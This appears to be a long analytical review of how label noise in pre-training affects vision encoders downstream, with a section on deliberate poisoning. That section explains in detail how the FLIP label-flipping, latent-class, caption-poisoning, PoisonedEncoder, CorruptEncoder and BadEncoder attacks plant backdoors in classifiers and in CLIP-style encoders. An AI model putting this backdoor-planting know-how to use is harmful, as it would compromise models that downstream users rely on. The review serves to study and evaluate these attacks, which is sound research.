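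In all of these tests, average accuracy fell when Chen and colleagues added 5% noise and kept falling as they added more. This result is harder to attribute to chance than the in-domain gain. If the five encoders were equally good, their accuracy would fall in exact order of increasing noise only once in 120 times, and it did so in each of the four sets. The size of the loss is less clear than its direction, because the study shows the averages in charts rather than tables. Chen and colleagues call the effect of the first 5% drastic, but in the charts it is part of a steady decline.

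On DomainNet, Chen and colleagues report that a probe on the 5% encoder did better than one on the clean encoder when tested on held-out images in the style it was trained on, but worse on the other styles. Noisy encoders therefore don't simply produce worse probes. A developer who checks a classifier only on held-out images from their own collection would miss the damage, and might even choose the noisier encoder. Users could still run into the problem later, when a new camera or a different hospital changes how the images look.

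### What fine-tuning removes

Fine-tuning can change the features, which a linear probe leaves fixed. Chen and colleagues repeated the tests with full fine-tuning on both architectures and with LoRA on ViT-B/16, where they placed the small trainable modules in the fully connected part of each transformer block. They ran each method on all the downstream training data with three seeds.

The pattern stayed the same under every method, but the gaps between clean and noisy encoders shrank as more weights could change. LoRA reduced both the in-domain gains and the out-of-domain losses, and full fine-tuning reduced them further. After full fine-tuning, the differences were no longer prominent for ResNet-50, but a clear gap remained for ViT-B/16.

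The gap persists in ViT-B/16, so training all the weights does not always erase the effect of pre-training noise. Thirty epochs on a modest dataset, at a low learning rate, may leave many weights close to their pre-trained values. Chen and colleagues describe ViT-B/16 as the larger model but do not test why the gap persists. Size could be the reason, but so could differences in architecture and training recipe.

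A smaller gap between the clean and noisy encoders also doesn't guarantee a better classifier, because fine-tuning could narrow the gap partly by making the clean encoder worse. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Kumar and colleagues that full fine-tuning can distort pre-trained features and do worse out of domain. Choosing a method therefore requires comparing the accuracies themselves as well as the gaps.

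### Detecting and outlining objects

To test whether the findings extend from classifying images to locating objects in them, Chen and colleagues used the class-name ResNet-50 encoders in four systems trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 118,000 training images. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet draw a box around each object, while Mask R-CNN and SOLOv2 mark its exact outline. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 100, which is higher when a system finds more of the objects, places them accurately and gives its correct detections the highest confidence.

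| System | Output | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | boxes | 38.5 | 38.6 | 38.6 | 38.4 | 37.9 |
| RetinaNet | boxes | 38.3 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 37.9 | 37.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | outlines | 31.3 | 31.4 | 31.3 | 31.2 | 30.3 |
| SOLOv2 | outlines | 32.2 | 32.7 | 32.4 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

Chen and colleagues read the small rises at 5% and 10% as further evidence that slight noise helps. Three of the four systems gain only 0.1 points at 5%. Because scores are rounded to one decimal, the true gain could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 0.2. The study doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, so readers can't tell whether such gains exceed the ordinary variation between two trainings of the same detector. SOLOv2 gains more, but a 0.5-point gain in one of four systems is weak evidence for a general benefit.

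The four systems are not independent tests either, because they all start from the same five encoders. The losses at 30% noise are larger, between 0.6 and 1.3 points, and appear in every system. They are still modest compared with the 6.85 points by which the same noise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet itself. Each system is trained extensively on COCO, which may repair part of the damage. It is unclear how much of the encoder could adapt during this training. Chen and colleagues write that developers usually freeze the deeper layers in this setting, whereas standard detection software more often freezes the early ones.

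### Noise in only some classes

Real label errors do not fall evenly on all classes. Chen and colleagues also tested what they call asymmetric noise, which affects only some classes. They used WordNet, a database of related words, to find the ImageNet classes whose names match those in CIFAR-100. They corrupted only the labels of images in those classes, at rates of 2.5, 5 and 10%, and pre-trained ResNet-50 on the resulting data. They then trained linear probes on five in-domain datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain the kinds of object whose labels were corrupted, and Food101, Caltech101 and EuroSAT, which served as unrelated tasks.

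Slight noise still raised average accuracy a little in both groups, but on the related tasks accuracy peaked and began to fall at a lower noise rate. Out-of-domain accuracy on DomainNet, which also shares classes with the corrupted set, fell at every noise rate. The features therefore seem to be damaged most for the classes with wrong labels, so an overall noise rate can hide a serious problem for one downstream task. If most of the errors in a pre-training set involve birds, for example, they are likely to harm a bird classifier more than a car classifier.

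The experiment doesn't cover the kind of asymmetric noise that human annotators produce. It limits errors to certain classes, but Chen and colleagues do not describe swaps between similar-looking classes, such as trucks and automobiles, which don't cancel out as random errors do. They also don't say whether 10% refers to the images in the affected classes or to the whole dataset. If it refers to the affected classes, the overall noise rate would be far lower than in the main experiments, which might partly explain why the results were mild.

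### The singular values of the features

Chen and colleagues examined the shape of the feature space to explain why noise might help in-domain and hurt elsewhere. They passed the images of a downstream dataset through an encoder and made each image's feature vector a row of a matrix. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_D$ of this matrix measure how strongly the features extend along perpendicular directions. Most feature vectors lie close to a single line if the first value is much larger than the rest, while the features spread over many directions if the values are similar.

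Two numbers summarise the list. With $q_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$ for each value's share of the total, they are

$$\text{SVE} = -\sum_{i=1}^{D} q_i \ln q_i, \qquad \text{LSVR} = -\ln q_1 .$$

Singular value entropy (SVE) is high when the singular values are nearly equal. The largest singular value ratio (LSVR) depends only on the leading direction's share of the total. Its name is misleading because the formula takes the negative logarithm of the ratio, so a higher LSVR means a weaker leading direction. Two invented encoders with four features each illustrate both measures.

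| Singular values | Shares | SVE | LSVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.51 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.92 |

Both measures are higher for the second encoder, whose singular values are closer to equal. If all four were equal, both measures would reach their maximum, $\ln 4 = 1.39$.

Pre-training noise changes real encoders in the same direction as the step from the first row to the second. As the noise rate rises, the largest singular value shrinks relative to the rest, the middle ones grow, and both SVE and LSVR increase. The captions in both versions of the study state that LSVR drops with noise, but according to the formula and the main text, LSVR rises as the largest singular value's share drops.

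Chen and colleagues connect each measure to one of their findings. They argue that a little noise makes the encoder use more directions, which gives a downstream classifier more useful information on in-domain tasks. At higher rates, the additional directions mostly encode the noise, and accuracy falls. Citing earlier work on domain adaptation, they also argue that the leading direction encodes the features that transfer best to new kinds of image. Noise weakens this direction, so accuracy on out-of-domain tasks falls even at low rates.

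The argument about entropy is hard to test. SVE keeps rising with noise while in-domain accuracy first rises and then falls, so the same change counts as useful structure at 5% noise and as memorised noise at 20%. A test would need to measure what the additional directions encode without relying on downstream accuracy. Flattening the singular values also usually raises both singular-value measures, as in the example, so they may describe one change rather than separate causes of the gain and the loss.

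The evidence linking an encoder's singular values to downstream accuracy is correlational. Chen and colleagues plotted singular value entropy (SVE) or the largest singular value ratio (LSVR) against linear-probe accuracy for each task and noise rate. The points cluster by task, so tasks differ from one another more than noise rates do. Label noise also changes many other properties of an encoder, and none of these comparisons varies the singular values alone. NMTune, their repair method based on these measures, raises in-domain accuracy, but it helps clean encoders about as much as noisy ones.

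A smaller $\sigma_1$ is also ambiguous because the formula does not subtract the average from the features. ResNet-50's features are never negative, so their average is far from zero, and the leading direction probably lies close to it. If so, a smaller $\sigma_1$ could partly reflect a smaller average, which is the same for every image and does not help to distinguish them. Subtracting the average first would show whether this matters.

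### Medical images and a rival explanation

*Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the extended journal version of the study. Later work calls the effect "catastrophic inheritance", though the losses in some tests are only around one point.

In *From Pretraining to Pathology*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2025) pre-trained on ImageNet-1K with noise rates from 0 to 30% and tested linear probes on chest X-rays and images of lymph-node tissue and skin lesions. Medical tasks are a demanding test because labelled images are scarce and look very different from those in ImageNet. The study reports that pre-training noise degrades performance on these tasks too. Two of the researchers, Hao Chen and Jindong Wang, also worked on the original experiments, so the study is not an independent replication.

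*From Pretraining to Pathology* explains the cause using the distribution of each feature instead of singular values, and reports that skewness and kurtosis fall as noise rises. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis how much of its variation comes from rare, extreme values. Both are high for a feature that stays near zero for most images and responds strongly to a few, perhaps those that show a wheel. Lower values suggest that noisy labels leave an encoder with fewer such selective features. This would fit with a flatter list of singular values, although neither result implies the other.

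*Stabilizing Feature Geometry in Noisy Pretrained Models for Robust Downstream Tasks*, a 2026 conference paper, accepts that pre-training noise harms downstream generalisation but disputes the explanation based on singular values. It argues that earlier methods consider only the strength of each direction and assume that the directions stay fixed, when in practice they change.

Two of the invented encoders could both have singular values of 6, 2, 1 and 1, and therefore the same SVE and LSVR. The leading direction might separate vehicles from animals in one and bright photographs from dark ones in the other. The first encoder would be far more useful for most tasks, but neither measure would show the difference. Similarly, noise that rotated the directions without changing their strength would do damage that the singular values don't show. Changes in the singular values are therefore better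 treated as a symptom of label noise than as the established way it harms downstream tasks.

### Hashtags and captions at web scale

Developers had pre-trained on imperfect web labels for years before these experiments. In 2018, Mahajan and colleagues at Facebook pre-trained image classifiers on about 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, with users' hashtags as labels. Hashtags often describe an occasion or a mood more than the objects in a picture, but after fine-tuning on ImageNet, the models were among the most accurate of their time. When the researchers replaced some of the hashtags at random, accuracy fell only slightly.

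That history fits the in-domain results of Chen and colleagues, but it doesn't show how much label errors reduce accuracy. The Instagram models show that a huge noisy dataset can produce better results than a much smaller clean one. Chen and colleagues kept the number of images fixed and changed only the labels to measure the effect of the errors. A developer may sensibly accept some noise to get a thousand times more images, even if the same images with clean labels would give higher accuracy. Tests on ImageNet and similar collections would also miss most of the out-of-domain damage.

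Chen and colleagues note that CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, which has about two billion image-text pairs, only just match those trained on the 400 million pairs that OpenAI had carefully cleaned. This suggests that models need more data when it is selected less carefully, in this case roughly five times as many pairs for the same performance. The two collections also differ in which subjects they cover and how people write the captions, so wrong captions can explain only part of the difference.

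The same difficulty affects attempts to measure the effect in models already in use. Chen and colleagues also worked with public encoders pre-trained on large noisy collections, including LAION-2B, but they could not repeat the detailed analysis on them because nobody has a clean copy of LAION-2B to train a comparison model on. Their own largest experiment used 27 million pairs, about 1% of LAION-2B, and they acknowledge that they have not tested larger scales. More data might further dilute random errors, but it would not reduce systematic ones, such as those caused by a habit that millions of users share when they choose hashtags.

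### Random text in language-model pre-training

Language models also train on flawed web data, and two studies from 2026 deliberately added random text to it. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often training fails. The researchers inserted random tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and predicts, into part of the training data for Meta's Llama 4, and trained models with about 0.5 to 5 billion parameters. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed well above its earlier minimum for at least 600 steps.

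None of the 20 runs on clean text diverged at any model size. At 5% noise, 15% of the runs diverged for a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters. Deeper models diverged more often. Noise drawn from only five tokens was more disruptive than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary. This difference may explain why Ru and colleagues (2025), who used noise from the full vocabulary, found only a modest rise in loss and no divergence.

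Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, measured how well the finished model predicts unseen clean text. They replaced whole training sequences with random tokens in their main experiments. They also tested a remedy, a short warm-up on artificial sequences with some internal structure. With this warm-up, a one-billion-parameter model at 15% noise reached the same final loss as without it, using 49% fewer natural-text tokens.

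We can infer little about wrong labels from these results, because random text is a different kind of corruption. A wrong class name gives the image a false target but leaves the image intact. In a language model, each token is first a target and then part of the input for later predictions, so a random token corrupts both. Random tokens also teach the model no specific falsehood, since its best strategy is to spread probability evenly over the tokens that might come next. Labelling a photograph of a truck "automobile", however, trains the encoder towards a particular mistake. A closer counterpart in text would be a fluent but false sentence, which neither form of random noise imitates.

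## How does deliberate label poisoning reach a downstream classifier?

An attacker can change an encoder with far fewer wrong labels than annotators produce by accident, because the attacker can choose errors that move the encoder's weights in similar directions. Researchers have poisoned captions or images, or altered an encoder's weights, to plant backdoors that carry over to new tasks. The evidence on poisoning class labels alone is narrower, because it comes from classifiers whose encoder and head were trained together and tested on the same task.

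### Errors that add up

Suppose an attacker changes the label of image $i$ from class $a$ to class $b$. Every training step on that image then moves the network's weights by an additional

$$\eta\, J_i^{\top}(e_b - e_a),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $J_i$ is the Jacobian of the image's class scores with respect to the weights, and $e_k$ is a vector with a one for class $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The direction of this movement depends on the image as well as on the two classes.

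Random label errors move the weights in mostly unrelated directions. The sum of $n$ such movements is only about $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as one of them, so 1,500 random errors move the weights about 39 times as far as one error does. If all 1,500 errors moved the weights in the same direction, the total would be 1,500 times as far, and real attacks fall somewhere between the two.

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduces an attack called FLIP, which is based on this principle. In its main example, the attacker changes 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10 so that the trained classifier labels trucks carrying a trigger as "deer". *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) reports that 1,297 of the changed labels are on trucks and 1,209 of the new labels are "deer". At least 1,006 trucks must therefore be labelled "deer",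 compared with about 17 if the same number of errors were spread evenly across all pairs of classes. The attack changes only 3% of all training labels, but about 26% of the labels on the 5,000 training trucks.

The choice of images matters as well as the choice of classes. When Jha and colleagues relabelled randomly chosen trucks as deer, they needed roughly ten times as many flips for a successful backdoor. Picking the images whose pixels best matched the trigger worked no better. The flips in FLIP share a less visible property, their effect on the network's weights.

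### A backdoor made of labels alone

FLIP starts from an ordinary backdoored network, which the attacker trains privately on images that carry the trigger. The attacker then looks for labels that would make the unaltered images change the weights in nearly the same way. Let $\theta$ be the weights at some point in training, $\theta'$ the weights after one step on the triggered images, and $\phi'$ the weights after one step on the clean images with altered labels. The procedure adjusts the labels to reduce

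$$\frac{\lVert \theta' - \phi' \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert^2}.$$

If this were zero at every step, the victim would end up with the backdoored network without training on a single triggered image. In practice the match is imperfect, and the attacker keeps only the label flips that the procedure ranks highest. The table shows how the attack's success grows with the number of flips, for a ResNet-32 with a faint wave pattern as the trigger.

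| Labels flipped | Share of training set | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92.4 | 0.1 |
| 150 | 0.3% | 92.3 | 12.4 |
| 300 | 0.6% | 92.1 | 54.9 |
| 500 | 1% | 91.7 | 87.2 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90.7 | 99.4 |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.9 | 99.8 |

These success rates are only for truck images with the trigger. The attack was weaker, but still worked, when Jha and colleagues put the trigger on images of every class except the target.

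Dey and Islam reproduced the main result. They trained the network three times on the flipped labels and got an average success rate of 99.7%, while clean accuracy fell by 3.1 points, compared with 2.5 in the original. They did not reproduce the result for a trigger made of small black-and-white corner patches, getting 32.4% success in a single run where Jha and colleagues report 99.9%. Jha and colleagues describe a patch in each corner, while Dey and Islam describe changing only nine pixels, which may explain some of the gap.

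The attack's success rate also varies with the setting. With 1,500 flipped labels, it was 69.5% for a VGG-19 network, 57.0% for a ResNet-18 on the larger Tiny-ImageNet collection, and 29.9% when the trigger consisted of three altered pixels. But the attacker does not need to know the victim's architecture. Labels designed for a ResNet-32 reached 98% on a ResNet-18, compared with 82.4% for labels designed for the ResNet-18 itself. Knowing the training images mattered more, so the flips seem to exploit a relation between the trigger and the data more than a peculiarity of one network.

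Labels can also carry a backdoor from one network to another. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns from a teacher's predictions instead of human labels. A conventional backdoor does not pass to the student, because the student is trained only on clean images, on which the teacher behaves normally. In one test the teacher's attack success rate was 99.9% and the student's was 0.2%. Jha and colleagues did pass a backdoor to the student with softFLIP, a variant that alters the predicted probabilities instead of flipping whole labels. The student learns the same task as the teacher, so the backdoor still does not transfer to a new task.

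In one FLIP experiment, Jha and colleagues took a clean, pre-trained vision transformer and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 flipped labels. The resulting classifier assigned 40% of triggered images to the attacker's class. Poisoned downstream labels can therefore introduce a backdoor even when the encoder is clean.

In the opposite case, a developer discards the head of a network trained on FLIP labels, keeps the encoder and trains a new head on clean labels for another task. The backdoor might carry over, because the features of the flipped images drift into the region of the target class during training, so the encoder changes as well as the head. But none of these success rates was measured with a new head on a poisoned encoder, so they don't show whether the backdoor would survive.

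### A class hidden under a known label

A label-only attack does not need a trigger. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes an attacker who adds training images of a class that the classifier isn't supposed to know and labels them all as one of the known classes. A building's access-control system could learn this way to treat an unauthorised group as authorised.

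In a test on CIFAR-10, the attack removed one class (the hidden class) from the list of valid labels and gave all its training images the label of another (the target class). Across all 90 combinations of hidden and target class, the resulting networks assigned an average of 93.4% of new images from the hidden class to the target class. The same experiment on ten classes of Tiny-ImageNet gave an average of 77.2%.

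A clean network also has to assign these images to one of the nine known classes. Yang and colleagues do not report how often it picks the target class, but the average follows from the design. For any hidden class, the shares going to the nine possible targets add up to 100%, so the average over all combinations of hidden class and target is 11.1%. Compared with this baseline, the attack has a large effect on both datasets.

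The attack also uses far more wrong labels than FLIP. Each attacked CIFAR-10 training set contains 5,000 mislabelled images, a tenth of the total, and half of the images labelled as the target class belong to the hidden class. The errors are easy to learn because no images of the hidden class are labelled correctly. They are also easy to overlook because an ordinary test set contains no images of that class. Attacked networks had a clean accuracy of 93.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.5% for clean networks.

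These networks were also trained end to end and tested on the same task. The hidden class may do less harm when the encoder is passed to a new classifier than the success rates suggest. Yang and colleagues searched for inputs that an attacked network classifies confidently even though their features don't match any known class. The resulting pictures often resembled the hidden class, with wings for aeroplanes and cat-like faces for cats, so the encoder evidently keeps some separate features for it. A new head trained with a correct label for the hidden class might be able to distinguish it, although this is a conjecture.

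An untargeted attacker, who only wants to lower overall accuracy, could simply flip labels at random, so a well-informed one could do at least as much damage as random noise with the same number of flips. Random noise at 30% lowered ImageNet accuracy by 6.9 points for the ResNet-50 that Chen and colleagues pre-trained on class names. Consistent swaps between similar classes should do more harm, but the FLIP and latent-class experiments can't show how much more because both attacks try to keep ordinary accuracy high.

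### Captions that name the attacker's class

The first clear evidence of transfer comes from image-text training. Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis devised an attack that adds a trigger to some images and gives them captions naming the target class, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP-style training then moves the features of the triggered images towards the features of their captions. A downstream classifier will label these images as dogs only if the features of real dog images are also close to those of the captions. The attack relies on the rest of the dataset to put them there.

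Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, found that this reliance is a weakness. They trained CLIP models on 500,000 image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, 500 (0.1%) of them poisoned, and then trained linear probes to recognise 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives the attack success rate for five target classes, including two dog breeds and a kind of parrot.

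| Target class | Clean encoder | Carlini and Terzis's attack | Zhang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 1.0 | 94 | 97.7 |
| Ski mask | 1.4 | 96 | 96.6 |
| Rottweiler | 1.7 | 0 | 57 |
| Komondor | 0.3 | 0 | 60.9 |
| Lorikeet | 1.9 | 0.1 | 89 |

The original attack fails on the last three classes because few pairs in the dataset mention them, so the model never properly learns what the names refer to. Zhang and colleagues teach the model the names by using half of their poisoned pairs to show a real member of the class with its correct name. The other half connect the trigger to the class name. Both attacks left the probe's clean accuracy within one percentage point of the 48.4% it reached with a clean encoder.

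The poisoning rate is far lower than the rate of accidental noise that encoders tolerate. When Chen and colleagues swapped 5% of captions at random, fifty times the share poisoned here, their ResNet-50 lost less than two points of zero-shot accuracy. The poisoned captions have a much larger effect because they all link the trigger to the attacker's chosen name, and the trigger appears nowhere else in the dataset to contradict that link.

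These attacks alter images as well as captions. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) describes an earlier attack that leaves the image unchanged and pairs it with text naming the wrong class. Because it corrupts only the caption, it is the closest of the attacks discussed here to label-only poisoning of an encoder. But it targets specific images the attacker chose in advance and does not install a trigger that works on any image.

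### Poisoned images without labels

An attacker can create false pairs even when an encoder learns from images alone, without labels. Contrastive training without labels usually takes two random crops of each image and teaches the encoder to give them similar features, on the assumption that both show the same thing. An image made from two unrelated parts breaks this assumption. If each crop shows a different part, the encoder learns to treat the two parts as alike, just as it does in supervised contrastive learning with images that wrongly share a label.

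PoisonedEncoder, an attack by Liu and colleagues, combines a picture that the attacker wants misclassified with a picture of the target class into one image. These combined images made up 1% of the pre-training data. In one setting, the average cosine similarity between the features of the chosen picture and those of the target class rose from 0.18 to 0.69. With encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in 80% of trials on classifying everyday objects and animals, 90% on detecting face masks and 50% on classifying satellite images.

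Each of these percentages comes from ten trials, each with one chosen picture. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate between about 44% and 97%, so the ranking of the three tasks is uncertain, though the transfer itself is clear enough. CIFAR-10 has no class for face masks or satellite scenes, so the target class doesn't have to be in the original pre-training data, because the attacker adds it with the poisoned images.

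Zhang and colleagues' CorruptEncoder attack uses the same weakness to install a trigger. Each poisoned image shows an object of the target class and, apart from it, the trigger, both on an unrelated background. With 650 such images, 0.5% of the pre-training set, the downstream classifier assigned 89.9% of triggered images to the target class, "African hunting dog", in a new task with 100 classes. An earlier attack, SSL-Backdoor, put the trigger directly on photographs of the target class and had a success rate of 14.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to both crops coming from the same photograph of the class, so that training does little to make the encoder associate the trigger with the animal.

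They also tested this explanation by changing how pre-training chooses crops. When the two crops had to lie close together, so that they rarely separated the object from the trigger, CorruptEncoder's success rate fell to 0.9%. The probe's clean accuracy also fell, from 61.2% to 56.3%, because ordinary training benefits from varied crops too.

### Altering the finished encoder

An attacker who can distribute an encoder doesn't need to poison its training data. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) considers an attacker who is either a dishonest provider or someone who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it. The attacker retrains the encoder to give images with the trigger nearly the same features as a reference picture of the target class, and to leave the features of all other images, including the reference picture, unchanged. Leaving those features unchanged preserves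 accuracy on clean images, so users have little reason to suspect anything.

Jia and colleagues pre-trained encoders on each of two small image collections and tested each encoder on three other collections. Attack success rates ranged from 95.0% to 99.7%. They also altered OpenAI's released CLIP encoder, with success rates above 99% on all three downstream datasets.

Some of these figures should be compared with how often clean models choose the target class. When the downstream task was reading house numbers and the target class was "one", classifiers on the two clean encoders already assigned 38% and 46% of triggered images to that class, because one is the most common digit. With CLIP as a zero-shot classifier, the attack reached 100% on house numbers, but the clean model classified only 11.7% of ordinary images correctly and already assigned more than half of the triggered ones to the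 target class. The results on other datasets, where the baselines are about 2–12%, are more convincing.

BadEncoder has the same effect on a downstream user as a successful poisoning attack and works under the same conditions. However, it involves no wrong labels, and inspecting the original pre-training data would not reveal it.

### What the downstream task must contain

The experiments differ in which classifier the trigger or the chosen image had to fool.

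| Attack | What the attacker corrupts | Classifier tested |
|---|---|---|
| FLIP | class labels | the network trained on them, or a new layer trained on them over a clean encoder |
| Latent-class attack | labels of added images | the network trained on them |
| Caption poisoning | images and captions | linear probe on a new task |
| PoisonedEncoder | unlabelled images | one-layer classifier on a new task |
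| CorruptEncoder | unlabelled images | linear probe on a new task |
| BadEncoder | encoder weights | small network on a new task, or zero-shot CLIP |

In the last four rows, the downstream training data are clean. The new classifier inherits the attack because the encoder places triggered images where it places the target class. For a linear probe, this can be made exact. Let $r$ be the features of a reference picture, and suppose the probe scores the target class $t$ higher than another class $k$ by a margin $m_k$. If a triggered image has features $r + \delta$, its margin changes by $(w_t - w_k)\cdot\delta$, where $w_t$ and $w_k$ are the probe's weight vectors. The triggered image is therefore certain to get the same answer as the reference picture if

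$$\lVert\delta\rVert < \frac{m_k}{\lVert w_t - w_k\rVert} \quad \text{for every other class } k.$$

With a margin of 2 and weight vectors whose difference has length 4, the features can be up to 0.5 apart. The attacker controls this distance, $\delta$, by poisoning or altering the encoder. The margin depends on a classifier that the attacker never sees. If the margin is negative, even a perfect match to the reference picture reproduces the classifier's mistake on that picture.

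Jia and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried three reference pictures of trucks in separate attacks, which had success rates of 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. The downstream classifier classified only the first picture as a truck. An attack that used all three pictures at once succeeded 99.2% of the time, so an attacker who is unsure which picture will work can use several.

PoisonedEncoder shows the same dependence across classes. In one task, its success rate was 100% for most target classes but only 11% for "dog", which the downstream classifier got right less than half the time. In CorruptEncoder, success on a pet-breed task rose from 72.1% to 93.6% when Zhang and colleagues added pictures of the target class to pull the reference objects closer to it. Downstream classifiers that recognise the target class well are thus easier to attack.

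More basically, the downstream task must include the target class. Zhang and colleagues argue that one poisoned encoder can compromise any task that does, whatever its other classes are. They tested this on three tasks sampled from ImageNet, all with African hunting dogs as the target class, and report success rates of 89.9, 91.6 and 90.1%. Their table gives 92.7 and 90.4% for the second and third tasks, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion. The results show that the attacker need not know the other classes. They are weaker evidence about tasks with a different kind of image, because all three tasks use ImageNet photographs and the same target class.

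The inequality suggests that the task doesn't need to include the reference picture's exact class. If a task has a general class "dog" but no hunting dogs, the classifier would probably label the reference picture a dog, and triggered images would get the same label. If the task concerns vehicles, the classifier still has to assign the reference picture to a class, perhaps "truck", and would tend to assign triggered images to that class too. The trigger would still cause errors, but the attacker could not choose the class without knowing more about the task. The three ImageNet tasks don't test either case.

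All four kinds of transfer experiment also kept the encoder fixed while the new classifier was trained, so they do not show how much fine-tuning would weaken the attack. Some evidence about fine-tuning comes from the Latent Backdoor Attack, which Yao and colleagues designed for transfer learning and Jia and colleagues used as a comparison. It plants a backdoor in a supervised "teacher" classifier, and the backdoor persists when someone fine-tunes the teacher for the target task. However, the attacker controls the teacher's training and needs a large set of labelled images from the target task, which is far more access than an attacker who can only change some labels has.

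## Does pre-training without labels avoid the problem?

Pre-training without labels mostly avoids the problem when the label errors are accidental. The encoder sees no labels during pre-training, so it cannot fit wrong ones, and if it then stays fixed, label noise can affect only the small classifier trained on top of it. This protection is weaker if developers fine-tune the encoder on noisy labels, and it does not cover poisoned images.

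### Retraining one part at a time

In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Noisy Label Learning*, Zhang and Yao (2020) tested which part of a network wrong labels harm most. They trained a network on clean CIFAR labels, then retrained either the encoder or the classifier on noisy labels and kept the other part unchanged. Retraining the encoder did about as much harm as training the whole network on noisy labels. When they retrained only the classifier, accuracy came close to the clean network's within a few epochs and stayed there. Both results held on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, under symmetric and asymmetric noise.

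Size probably explains part of the difference. A linear classifier for ten classes on 2,048 features has 20,490 weights, while a ResNet-50 encoder has about 23 million, which gives it far more capacity to memorise individual errors. The test also made the classifier look better than it would in practice, because the fixed encoder had already learned from the clean labels of the same images, and developers with noisy labels don't have such an encoder.

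Self-supervised pre-training, which uses no labels, is an alternative to pre-training with labels. Most of the studies below use SimCLR, a contrastive method that trains on pairs of copies of each image after randomly cropping, recolouring and blurring them.

### Accuracy after pre-training on the same images

Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise*, pre-trained a ResNet-50 with SimCLR on the CIFAR images, then fine-tuned the whole network on noisy labels for the same images. With ordinary cross-entropy and 90% symmetric noise, the network reached 82.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same architecture pre-trained on a labelled, shrunken version of ImageNet reached 62.7%. Fewer than 90% of the labels were wrong, because Ghosh and Lan drew each replacement label from all ten classes, including the true one. About 19% of the images in a class therefore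 had the right label, compared with 9% for each wrong label.

The advantage disappeared under asymmetric noise. At a 40% noise rate, the SimCLR network was 1.8 points behind the ImageNet one on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 points ahead on CIFAR-100.

In *Pre-Train To Gain*, a preprint still under review, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) measured the effect of pre-training when no training method designed for noisy labels is used. They pre-trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on the images of the noisy dataset, then fine-tuned it for 10 epochs on the noisy labels. The comparison network started from random weights and had only the 10 epochs of labelled training. They then audited the labels with each network, flagging those that did not fit its predictions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong labels that the audit flags and the share of correct labels that it does not flag. The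 table gives averages over five seeds on CIFAR-10.

| Symmetric noise | Test accuracy, from scratch | Test accuracy, SimCLR first | Audit balanced accuracy, from scratch | Audit balanced accuracy, SimCLR first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3 | 88.6 | – | – |
| 20% | 80.4 | 86.5 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 40% | 73.0 | 82.8 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 60% | 59.5 | 77.5 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 80% | 27.3 | 57.2 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

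Pre-training adds 5.4 points even when every label is correct, so this part of the gain is unrelated to noise. It may come from the 100 extra epochs. The gain grows to 30 points at 80% noise, which is better evidence of robustness.

Szczecina and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of wrong labels found with the share of flags that are correct. These scores are misleading at high noise rates. At 80% noise, the pre-trained network's audit scores 0.76, but flagging every label would score 0.89. Balanced accuracy avoids this because flagging every label always scores 0.5. The preprint is also inconsistent about whether the audited labels belong to the training set or the test set, which matters because errors are easier to find in labels that the network was not trained on.

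The benefit was smaller for human errors. On CIFAR-100N, where people mislabelled about 40% of the images, SimCLR raised accuracy by 3.7 points. The gain was 9.0 points with 40% synthetic noise on CIFAR-100 and 3.2 points with clean labels, so nearly all of the gain on CIFAR-100N may be the ordinary benefit of pre-training. The gain may be smaller with human errors because the mislabelled images resemble the wrong class, so an encoder trained without labels may confuse them too. Szczecina and colleagues pre-trained for only 50 epochs in the human-noise test, but this is a less likely reason because they found that longer pre-training added little.

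Pre-training on the noisy dataset's own images also worked better than starting from ImageNet weights when noise was high. On CIFAR-10, the ImageNet network was slightly better at 20% noise, 3.5 points worse at 60% and 23 points worse at 80%.

### One large singular value per subclass

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, give a mathematical explanation for a linear classifier on a fixed encoder. They divide each class into subclasses, which for trucks might be fire engines and pick-ups. They then consider all the altered copies that cropping and recolouring could produce, and the probability that any two copies come from the same original image. They make two assumptions about these probabilities:

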